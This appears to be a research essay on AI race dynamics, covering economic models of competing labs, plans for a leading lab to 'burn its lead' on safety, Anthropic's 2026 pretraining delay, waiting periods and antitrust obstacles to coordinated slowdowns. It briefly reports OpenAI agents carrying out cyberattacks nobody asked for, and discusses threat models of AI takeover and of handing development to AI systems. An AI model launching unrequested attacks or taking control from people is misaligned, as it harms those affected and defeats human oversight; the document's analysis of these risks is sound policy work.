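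A follower's behaviour may also depend on how far behind it is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), another preliminary GovAI draft, models two states competing for a decisive military or political advantage. Each state's technical knowledge grows partly by chance, so the one behind may catch up. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version of the technology that it understands well, or deploy a stronger version that is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster for both states.

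Stafford and colleagues found that a wide gap is safer than a close race if the two sides are only moderately hostile, or if the follower is too far behind to have much chance even by cutting corners. In either case, the follower waits unless it catches up. But if hostility is high and the follower is fairly capable, the follower gambles, and the risk falls if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to the end of a running race, where runners who are neck and neck are unlikely to cheat if they might be caught, and those far behind give up, but a runner slightly too far back to win honestly may take a short cut.

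This is a serious problem for the idea that any increase in a careful lab's lead is good. A lead can be long enough to make the follower desperate but too short to make it give up. The United States and China distrust each other, and the American lead over China arguably fits that description better than the gaps between American companies do.

Safety research can also increase the risk in this model. Making a risky technology somewhat safer can lead a state to deploy a more dangerous version than it otherwise would have. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements always reduce the risk, and this level is lower when hostility is high. If a leader shares its safety methods with a friendly but ambitious follower, those methods might therefore need to be very good to reduce the risk.

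There is a little experimental evidence that people take more risks when they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a game where safe development moved a player forward one step per round and unsafe development one and a half. Unsafe choices also brought a larger immediate reward, but they increased the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

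The experiment did not support its preregistered hypotheses. Players chose unsafe development about equally often at 60% and 90%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a later exploratory analysis of 338 participants, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Being ahead made them less likely to choose it, but this effect was barely statistically significant in one full version of the analysis and not significant in the other. The effect also depended on the player's own previous choice. Setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment provides little evidence about disasters that would affect everyone.

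### The number of companies

In some recent economic models, the number of competitors matters more than which one leads. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays arrival. If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI arrives earlier and is more dangerous.

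Firms also expect to gain from achieving AGI only if there are fewer of them than a critical number. Above that number, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well try to win. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but the effect on risk reverses at the critical number. Below that number, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of the money on safety.

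In this model, a careful lab would reduce the danger by buying or merging with a rival, but would increase it by joining the race and behaving like the others. A newcomer could act differently, though. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a cautious public project can improve matters in some circumstances, and the Harris School article reports that a firm's credible commitment to go slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too. The result about adding firms assumes a fixed pool of resources, so if a new lab attracts investment that would otherwise have gone outside AI, total spending on speed could grow by more than the model implies.

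*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a similar problem, in which three identical labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on capability research. Gan looked at the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs get through it in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance is 4.1%. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are illustrations and not estimates.

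The labs in Gan's model are identical, so none of the danger comes from having the wrong lab in front. Each lab hurries because it gains from arriving early and bears only part of the risk it adds. If only one lab adopts a slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way to that pace, and the risk falls much less than it would if a rule held every lab to it.

Gan also found that the labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings immediately, since none could get ahead. In the 2013 model, a very large lead makes the winner careful because the follower can't catch up. Both conditions remove the reward for a small burst of speed. Real open-source releases remove only some of that reward, because they come much later than the research behind them and leave a lot out.

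### Who deploys first

In the 2013 model, the race ends when someone builds powerful AI. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, studied when two companies would deploy systems that might be unsafe. A company can deploy in the first period, which reveals to everyone whether its system is safe, or spend that period on private testing, which detects some unsafe systems but not all. Deploying first brings a larger share of the market. The two systems are similar, so if one fails, the other is more likely to fail too.

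Competition can make companies deploy too early or too late. If deploying first brings a large advantage, both companies may deploy in the first period even though they would earn more together by waiting. This is more likely when their systems are similar, because if one company's system is safe, its rival's probably is too, and deploying first gives the company a head start over that rival. If private testing is poor and the systems are similar, each company may instead wait for the other to find out whether the technology works. As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, the companies go from deploying too early to deploying too little, and eventually neither would deploy in the first period even if they cooperated.

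A follower can learn about its own system's safety from the leader's deployment. Suppose each system has a 20% chance of being unsafe, private testing detects half of unsafe systems, and the correlation between the leader's system being unsafe and the follower's being unsafe is 0.5. If the follower's own test finds nothing wrong, it should lower its estimate of the chance that its system is unsafe from 20% to about 11%. If the leader has also deployed a system, the estimate falls to about 5% if that system proved safe and rises to about 43% if it proved unsafe.

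A careful leader may therefore help its rivals avoid a mistake by deploying first, but it has to take the risk itself. If it waits, it may learn from a less careful rival's failure. In the model, companies can withdraw an unsafe system after the first period and prevent further harm. That assumption is reasonable for many commercial failures, but not for an irreversible catastrophe.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, examined that harder case and found that a larger catastrophe may do nothing to delay deployment. Let V be the value of winning, I the cost of deploying, D the cost of a catastrophe to each competitor, and π the chance that deployment is safe. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

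- deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- waiting while the rival deploys: −(1 − π)D

The expected harm from catastrophe is the same in both cases and cancels out when a lab compares them, so the lab deploys whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

The result is different if a lab believes it is safer than its rival. Its advantage from deploying first then includes an extra term, D(π_self − π_rival), which Tan calls the saviour premium. The premium grows with D, the loss from a catastrophe, so a lab that fears a catastrophe more has more reason to hurry. If the lab thinks its own chance of success is 95% and its rival's is 80%, the premium is 0.15D. If D is more than about 6.7 times the cost of deployment, the lab would deploy first even if winning were worth nothing to it.

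Hurrying would be right if the lab's belief were correct, the rival were about to deploy, and the lab's success removed the danger from the rival. But if both labs think they are the safer one, both hurry and at least one is wrong. Karnofsky warns that labs will find it easy to judge their own systems safer. Tan's remedies change what the labs stand to gain or lose, without changing their order in the race. One is a large deposit that a lab forfeits if it deploys without independent safety certification, and another is sharing the prize with the loser.

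### Leaders that stop and wait

Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy if the lab doesn't. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between pausing and racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. If losing control would do enough harm, both states pause out of self-interest. If the harm would be smaller, the outcome depends on the size of the lead. States that are nearly level both race, because each fears that the other will get there first. With a larger gap, the leader may pause while the follower races for a small chance to overtake, an outcome the paper calls subversion.

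A larger lead can make the leader less careful if AI is a continuing business rather than a single prize. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two firms whose profits at every moment rise with their own capability and fall with their rival's. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and disaster is possible only while the more capable firm is ahead of that knowledge. The leader can pause until safety catches up, but the follower keeps developing. The further behind the follower is, the longer the leader must wait for the follower and the more profit the leader gives up, so a large lead can make the leader less willing to pause.

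The model has three possible outcomes, depending on how dangerous racing is. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. When the effective risk of disaster is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace. When it is above (1 − g)α, a constant full-speed race can't last, because a leader would gain by slowing down briefly. Between those values, a full-speed race and a safe pace are each stable.

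In one example the limits are 0.5 and 1, the effective risk is 0.9, and the leader has a small lead. If the leader slows down and the follower races throughout, the leader earns about 1.5% less than it would by racing from the start. If the follower would slow down after catching up, the leader does better by waiting for it to catch up. The leader's decision therefore depends on what it expects the follower to do once they are level. A new leader that is no more cautious than the old one could still change the outcome if the follower trusted it more.

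Better information helps in this setting, unlike in the 2013 model, where teams choose their safety level once and can't respond to each other. If firms can hide new models before deploying them, each can build a lead before its rival reacts. When the risk is moderate, the firms can keep to a safe pace only if the delay between building and deploying a model is short enough. When the risk is high, they can do so regardless of the delay. Since Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models back, a rival looking only at public releases would be late to notice a broken promise.

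Transparency alone may not be enough to make firms stop in time. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can't restart once they stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, there is a limit to how far they push the technology. If they find out too slowly, they may race until disaster is certain, because neither can count on the other to stop in time. The same can happen if each firm doubts that its rival is rational enough to stop at all, and when trust is very low, it happens in every equilibrium. At intermediate levels of trust, speeding up detection can at first make an early stop harder to sustain, because each firm would rather wait to see the other stop than stop first.

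## What can a leader gain by slowing itself down?

A company that is ahead can slow or stop its work on capabilities, spend the time on safety, and speed up again before a rival passes it. People in the field call this *burning the lead*. It is the simplest of the proposed uses of a lead because the company doesn't have to persuade or stop anyone else.

*Have we already lost?* (2026), a look back at the AI safety community's plans, says the aim in 2024 was to "buy time to burn", mainly through companies' voluntary promises to pause if their models became dangerous. Winning the race by many months and then spending that lead was a distant second choice. By early 2026 many of the policy plans had failed, and Anthropic looked more likely than before to gain and keep a lead, so the second choice had become more relevant.

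### Plan C

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorted responses to the danger of AI takeover by how much political will they need:

| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | about 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months |
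| D | A small team inside a company, with limited computing power | none set aside |
| E | Almost nobody | none set aside |

He put the risk of AI taking over at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, with the other plans in between. These figures are one informed person's judgements, not results from an experiment or a model.

The leading company could be equally far ahead under Plans C and D, but its managers are willing to use up that lead by slowing down only under Plan C. Under Plan D, the company races on while the safety team does what it can. A lead is therefore of little use for safety unless the people in charge are willing to give it up. Greenblatt concluded that most effort should go into advancing Plans C and D, which depend heavily on the staff and leaders of AI companies. That supports putting careful people in charge of the leading lab, but persuading those already in charge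 to act as carefully would have the same effect.

A more detailed version of Plan C starts with a responsible company that is one to 12 months ahead. Its leaders will accept large costs to lower the risk, such as slowing down for several months, but they still lean towards going ahead. The plan has four phases:

1. **Preparation.** The company gets ready while its models are still too weak to threaten a catastrophe by themselves or to speed up safety research very much. This phase ends when AI roughly triples the pace of the labour that goes into AI research.
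2. **Advance.** The company keeps raising capabilities and uses its models for as much safety work as it can. It stops at a chosen level, where a model would be able to run both AI development and safety research if people could trust it to.
3. **Pause.** The company stops raising general capabilities. It spends most of its lead on making the models trustworthy and on improving their safety work.
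4. **Handover.** The AI systems take over the job of developing their successors and managing the risks.

The company keeps part of its lead for the last phase because the AI systems will also need time to work carefully. A company that is eight months ahead might pause for six months and keep two. Rivals are still close behind after the handover, and the company's AI systems would have to stay ahead of them, share safety methods with them or find a way to delay them.

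By the plan's own account, an AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows it, because a few months is too little time. Real companies are expected to do worse, by racing past the level at which they should have stopped and then letting AI systems gradually take over as people lose track of the work.

### Why pause late?

Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who has written a series of posts on slowing AI, argues that time is more useful shortly before somebody deploys a dangerous system than years earlier. By then, models can help with safety research, researchers have a better idea of what dangerous systems will look like, and governments and companies are probably more attentive. A company also needs to have a model before it can spend the extra time and resources required to make that model safe, known as the alignment tax.

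*Slowing AI* points out that a leading lab that uses up its lead by slowing down now can't use it later. Stein-Perlman therefore thinks that a careful lab shouldn't slow down early on its own. Doing so would delay dangerous AI slightly, but less careful labs would overtake the careful one and build the systems that matter. He also worries that a temporary ban on very large training runs would hold back the leaders while everyone else caught up. More companies would then be close to the front, and an agreement between them would be harder to reach.

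One objection is that this assumes politics would stay the same. If a leading lab shut down its research for safety reasons, governments and other researchers might take the danger much more seriously, as some did when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton began warning about it publicly. Rivals might also be slower to catch up than Stein-Perlman assumes, because they would have to find the next advance themselves.

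A late pause may also be very short. In the earlier example, a three-month lead shrank to about 18 days when both companies became five times as fast at AI research. If AI also makes safety research five times as fast, researchers can do as much safety work in those 18 days as they could have done in the original three months, and they have more advanced models to study, so waiting was the right decision. But some of the work can't be sped up, such as getting managers to understand an alarming result and agree on what to do. For that work, the company would have been better off pausing while its lead was still three months.

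Under Plan C, a company should pause earlier if it can no longer keep its models under control, or if its lead is long enough for both an early pause and a late one. Weak security is another reason to pause early. If rivals make most of their progress by stealing the leader's models and methods, they will slow down when the leader does, so the leader loses very little by pausing early.

It is also hard to know when "late" is. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, suggests that superintelligence may arrive by early 2028 if nobody slows down. He argues that unless the leading company solves alignment during a period of very fast progress, avoiding catastrophe may well require a pause or aggressive pacing within six to 12 months. *Pacing* means limiting how fast capabilities advance, without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up.

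Dario Amodei has changed his mind about when to slow down. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that proposals to pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He compares studying the models of that period to learn about dangerous AI with experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models.

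Two developments persuaded Amodei that companies should slow down now. AI has been speeding up AI research since about the summer, and a group of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in what he calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. The damage was small, but he fears that within six to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over computers across the entire internet.

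### What the time might be worth

Two forecasters estimated the chance that a careful leader, Karnofsky's imaginary company with its lead of six months to two years, would avoid a catastrophe caused by AI. One said 25% and the other said 56%. They thought that a few months of full-time study might move the first estimate to anywhere between 10% and 50%, and the second to anywhere between 42% and 78%.

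The more pessimistic forecaster thought that success would probably require new theoretical ideas, and doubted that the company could keep the world safe for many years while it looked for them. But this forecaster might have been much more pessimistic about a company with a lead of less than six months.

Both the pessimist and the optimist expected extra effort to make little difference. As a proxy for doubling the effort, they considered what would happen if half of the people working on AI risk, weighted by talent, disappeared. The pessimist expected a relative reduction of 3% in the chance of success, which would lower their forecast from 25% to about 24.3%. The optimist expected a relative reduction of 0.4%, which would lower theirs from 56% to about 55.8%. The pessimist argued that the result depends mostly on how hard alignment turns out to be, which nobody can change. Having more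 researchers is different from having more time with a powerful model, so these estimates don't settle the value of a pause, but they are a reason not to expect too much from one.

A leader that pauses also risks losing its lead. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley illustrates Anthropic's position with an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic moves quickly and a 60% chance if another company does. On those figures, Anthropic would make things worse by simply dropping out.

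Dearnaley's example can be extended to a temporary pause. Suppose that pausing would raise Anthropic's own chance of success from 80% to 90%, that a rival would overtake it during the pause with probability q, and that whoever finishes first decides the outcome. The pause is then worthwhile if:

0.9(1 − q) + 0.6q > 0.8

This is true when q, the chance of losing first place, is less than one third. Anthropic should pause while q stays below that level, and then resume.

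Whether the pause is worthwhile depends a lot on how likely Anthropic thinks its rivals are to succeed. If they would also have an 80% chance of success, the left-hand side becomes 0.9(1 − q) + 0.8q, and the pause is worthwhile unless Anthropic is certain to be overtaken. A lab that considers itself safer than its rivals will therefore find slowing down worthwhile in fewer cases.

### Anthropic's six weeks

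Anthropic slowed itself down in November 2026, when it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of security and alignment before starting, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. These transfers are closer to Plan C than the delay is, because a pause reduces risk only if people use it for safety work.

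Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. We can't tell from one morning's trading what investors were thinking, but they evidently did not see the delay as a serious commercial loss.

It is harder to say how much of its lead Anthropic gave up. If it was three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks would be half its lead. But other research continued, and one reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader thought somebody inside the company would expose a fake pause. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees, and Amodei regards such people as the main way to verify promises about pacing. Dearnaley says safety problems forced OpenAI to slow down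 by about the same amount in the autumn. If he is right, Anthropic lost little ground to OpenAI.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is wary of treating any single decision as proof of Anthropic's character. He says that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes compel its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see.

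Anthropic also announced that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days after finishing a new frontier model before using it for capabilities research. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days, and compares the rule to the control rod that keeps a nuclear reaction in check.

A waiting period delays a company by less than its full length, because researchers carry on with the previous model. If each new model makes research 20% faster than the last one, researchers do as much in 14 days with the old model as they would in about 11.7 days with the new one, so the company loses only about 2.3 days. This loss recurs with every new model and adds up to about two weeks after six models.

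Eli Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much delay these measures would cause. Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate for superintelligence |
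|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities | – |
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| 60-day wait (60 to 90 days for Lifland) | about 2 months for AI research; 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work | 126 days |

The two sets of estimates share a model, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Lifland stresses that his figures for the longer wait are very uncertain, and thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. The figures for the waiting periods also assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has committed to 14 days only as an experiment.

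The six-week delay that Amodei called very substantial would thus postpone dangerous AI by less than a week. His description and this estimate could both be right, because six weeks is long enough for a company to lose its place in the race, but the arrival of dangerous capabilities depends on research progress, which Anthropic didn't stop. The delay may still serve the purpose Anthropic gave, since better protection for its model weights would make it harder for a rival to steal the next model.

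### A year or two, or many years

Lifland supports the waiting period and sees some value in practising it, but he doesn't think a slowdown on this scale can make AI safe. He believes researchers need more than a year or two to learn with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI helping them, and that getting the risk very low would take many years. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so he concludes safety probably requires an international agreement. He would like the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

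Amodei's essays are more optimistic about how much time is needed. He wrote in September that "even an extra year or two" before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to improve alignment. He still thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

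Most of this disagreement is about how hard alignment is. Mowshowitz argues that Amodei must believe competent management and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. He also complains that Amodei asserts this more than argues for it. Neither Amodei nor Lifland can point to a superintelligent system that anyone has aligned, or tried to align, so both are extrapolating from much weaker models.

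Anthropic's measures fall well short of the year or two that Amodei himself wants to gain. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year, and they point out that his proposals, in their current form, would not meet his target. No American company has a lead of a year or two to give up. Amodei was writing about a coordinated slowdown, which he said would let companies do the work without losing their commercial position or the American lead. He acknowledged that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

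### Letting a rival overtake

A company could go further than Plan C and stop advancing capabilities without trying to keep its lead. It would put all its staff and computing power into safety and offer the results to whichever company built the most powerful systems. It would give up so much that governments and competitors might believe its warnings. OpenAI's old promise to stand aside was a conditional version of this idea.

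The main objection is that the company that takes the lead may ignore the safety methods or use them badly. This could easily be true, but it is also a convenient belief for anyone who wants to keep the lead. Plan C doubts that any chief executive would agree to be overtaken, but finds it quite plausible that agreeing will look like the obviously right choice in hindsight.

The case for standing aside is stronger if a lab's own tests go badly. The lab that spends most on safety will not always end up with the safest system. Suppose that a careful lab has a 10% chance of making its system safe and a less careful rival has a 4% chance. If the careful lab has a perfect test, it will find nine times out of ten that its system is unsafe. It would then do better to let the rival try than to deploy its own system, and better still to persuade the rival to wait as well. Labs could make use of such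 test results by agreeing to deploy whichever system turned out safest.

A company in second place can also stop. If it has no chance of winning, it may prefer to lose to a leader that isn't in a hurry. If the leader can see the pause and trusts it, the leader can slow down too. The writer who proposed this in an online forum has since mostly abandoned it, partly because a short pause no longer seemed nearly enough to solve alignment. The plan also requires a company to know that it has lost, and the top American companies are too close together for any of them to be sure of that.

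### Rivals that keep going

Slowing down lowers a lab's action risk but doesn't directly affect what other labs do. In the earlier example of a careful lab joining two careless ones, the total risk was 39.2%. If a pause made the careful lab's system perfectly safe, the total would fall to 36%, the same as if the careful lab had never existed.

The same limit appears in *Racing to Ruin*, where Fudenberg and Koh assume the danger lasts as long as either of two firms is still developing the technology. When the risk is high compared with the profits from going further, each firm would like to stop only if the other does. They quote two chief executives who seemed to feel this way at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that, but an enforceable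 agreement was very hard to reach.

A pause can still affect rivals if they use what the careful lab learns or depend on its models. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, expect a slowdown by American companies to slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. This argument applies to American companies as a group; if Anthropic alone slowed down, Chinese companies could keep learning from OpenAI and Google.

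Rivals may also follow a leader's example. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would promise to stay within these limits until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that such a limit would help, but less than other forms of pacing, partly because companies could find ways to build very capable models without low perplexity. Pachocki wants developers to slow down together, so his proposal doesn't show that OpenAI would slow down if Anthropic did so alone.

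## Can a leader delay its rivals?

A leader that pauses has only as much time as its nearest rival needs to catch up. To get more time, it has to slow the rival down. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern challenges people who favour racing to say how they would do this. Gwern's example is about countries. Suppose the United States builds AGI a year or two before China, and the Chinese government, now knowing that AGI is possible, declares an emergency and starts racing in earnest. Gwern asks what happens next.

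Gwern considers several options for the United States. It could hack China's AI programmes, lobby the United Nations to ban them and approve air strikes, or buy China off by licensing the technology to it. It could also do nothing and have a year of rapid growth before China's systems arrived. Gwern doubts a government would carry out any of the drastic options. Asking the AI for a better idea doesn't count as a plan, because the AI may only suggest things that people have already refused to do.

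A company has fewer options than a country, since it has no army and must obey the law. Some of its options depend on being ahead, while others depend on money or political influence:

| Way to delay rivals | What it mainly needs | Does it need a capability lead? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping research secret and blocking copying | Good security | Yes, or there is little worth copying |
| Buying up chips and staff | Money | No |
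| Taking customers | A better or cheaper product | It helps |
| Mergers and agreements to stand down | A willing rival and legal permission | It helps |
| Government restrictions on rivals | Political influence | No |
| Coercion | Overwhelming technical superiority or a state's backing | Yes, unless a state does it |

### Keeping secrets

Without anyone's permission, a leader can stop publishing its methods, guard its model weights, keep its best models for internal use and close accounts used to collect its models' answers in bulk. As early as 2018, OpenAI expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much research it published.

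The delay depends on how much of the rival's progress comes from copying the leader's methods and outputs. If copying accounts for a third of that progress and the leader stops all of the copying, the rival makes eight months of progress in a year, a delay of four months. If copying accounts for only a twentieth, the delay is about 18 days.

Z.AI's missed release date suggests that blocking distillation can delay a Chinese company somewhat, though the evidence comes from one anonymous source. Secrecy probably delays the leader's closest rivals less, because they have similar researchers and are working on the same problems. It also can't hide that something works, which is why Gwern expects the first AGI to prompt other countries to start their own projects. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden AI models can also make it harder for rivals to keep to a safe pace.

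### Chips, staff and customers

A company with enough money could sign long contracts for chips and data centres, leaving less for everyone else. This is imaginable because the supply chain depends on a few companies. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has close to a monopoly on advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML has one on a type of machine needed to make them.

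But the leader's rivals can also sign long contracts, and some of them are among the richest companies. Google designs its own AI chips. Altman acknowledges that OpenAI buys huge amounts of computing power compared with its revenue, and says the aim is to make AI cheap and widely available. A company trying to keep chips from its rivals would place the same orders, so outsiders can't infer OpenAI's motive from its purchases.

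The effect of buying chips also depends on how the buyer uses them. If it uses them to train better models, it lengthens its lead by speeding itself up, and dangerous AI arrives sooner. To gain time for the world, it would have to use the extra computing power for safety research or for serving customers, or leave it idle, which few investors would fund.

Hiring a rival's researchers slows the rival and brings their knowledge to the leader. However, a careful lab tends to attract the people who worry most about safety, so the rival may become less cautious as well as slower. Researchers can also leave the leader and start another competitor, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI.

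Taking customers from a rival deprives it of revenue it could have spent on its next model. Customers sometimes switch for reasons other than quality. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, Desmarais (2026) reports that some users boycotted ChatGPT in favour of Anthropic's Claude when OpenAI signed a deal with the US Department of War in February 2026, after Anthropic had refused to give the government unrestricted use of its models. By September, Anthropic had reported two profitable quarters in a row and was beating OpenAI at its own game, in the words of the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*.

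None of this shows that OpenAI's research slowed down. A company that loses customers can borrow or raise money from investors, and Google can pay for AI out of its advertising profits. Even when lost sales shrink a company's research budget, the effect may take a year or more to reach its models, longer than American companies' leads over one another. The strategy also makes it harder to be cautious, because a lab that wants to take its rivals' customers has to keep releasing its best models.

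### Mergers and OpenAI's promise to stand down

Buying a rival would turn two racing labs into one, which reduces the danger in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. But the top companies are now too expensive for this to be realistic. Desmarais put Anthropic's valuation in April 2026 at $800 billion, level with OpenAI's. Competition authorities could also block a merger of that size.

A leader could instead pay a rival to stop, or offer it a share of the profits. The rival would want at least what it expected to earn by racing. If it thought it had a one-in-three chance of winning a trillion-dollar prize, it would ask for at least $333 billion or so, minus whatever it saved by stopping. Such payments could also encourage people to found new labs in the hope of being bought out.

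In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful project that gets close to AGI first, and to help that project without asking for payment. The Charter's example of a trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would settle the details with the other project case by case.

If a careless lab kept such a promise, the benefit could be large. In the earlier example of two careless labs and one careful one, the total risk falls from 39.2% to 24% when one careless lab drops out.

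It isn't clear whether OpenAI's promise to step aside still stands. Altman's 2026 principles left it out, which Desmarais took to mean that OpenAI would no longer keep it. But the Charter, which contains the promise, was still on OpenAI's website in June.

OpenAI has never used the clause, and the wording makes it easy to avoid. Felstead notes that the Charter doesn't say what counts as a safety-conscious project or as close to AGI. OpenAI also decides whether another lab qualifies. It would have to conclude that a competitor was both ahead and trustworthy, even though the top companies are only months apart and each can find reasons to consider itself the safest. Some forecasts, such as Jurkovic's, would already satisfy the two-year condition, but a forecast that AGI is near doesn't identify who will build it.

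OpenAI's circumstances have also changed since it published the Charter. Willison (2026), a software developer who has tracked the wording of OpenAI's agreements, dates the Charter to April 2018, more than a year before Microsoft invested in the company. OpenAI now has investors who expect it to compete. Altman has also described a different goal. He wrote in 2026 that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the answer is for nobody to have the ring, which is hard to reconcile with helping one project to finish first.

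A careful lab in the lead also can't invoke the clause to delay others, because the clause is a promise by the follower. The lab can only behave in a way that might persuade the follower to keep that promise.

### What antitrust law allows

Even if rivals are willing to slow down, agreeing to do so may break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm, a test called the rule of reason.

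In the kind of joint pause that Felstead considers, a lab would tell its competitors when a model failed a safety test, and all the labs would stop developing similar models until they had dealt with the risk. He thinks this could be the most practical and useful safety measure available. But a court could see it as an agreement among competitors to produce less, a classic violation of the Sherman Act.

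The same problem affects the assist clause. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, because a violation requires an agreement between at least two parties. But it would need the other project's consent to assist it, and their arrangement might be an illegal agreement to restrict output. Anthropic's six-week delay avoided this problem because Anthropic acted alone.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some antitrust protection. Courts judge qualifying projects by the rule of reason, and successful plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses instead of three times that amount. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead wants Congress to amend it to allow temporary, reviewable pauses tied to specific dangers. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could also replace the guidelines on cooperation that they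 withdrew in December 2024.

In September 2026 the issue moved from law journals to the courts. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman supported Amodei's call for companies to coordinate on pace, with a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety discussions, and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. Altman then said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption. A day later its head of policy, Chris Lehane, revealed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Lehane said the aim was to "prioritize safety", according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026).

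On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) identifies paying subscribers as the alleged victims. The plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and press reports, without leaked emails or confidential witnesses, and they don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). They argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows that the companies knew the legal risk, and that Altman's refusal to wait shows intent. If courts accept this reasoning, plaintiffs will be able to use a company's advance request for permission as evidence against it.

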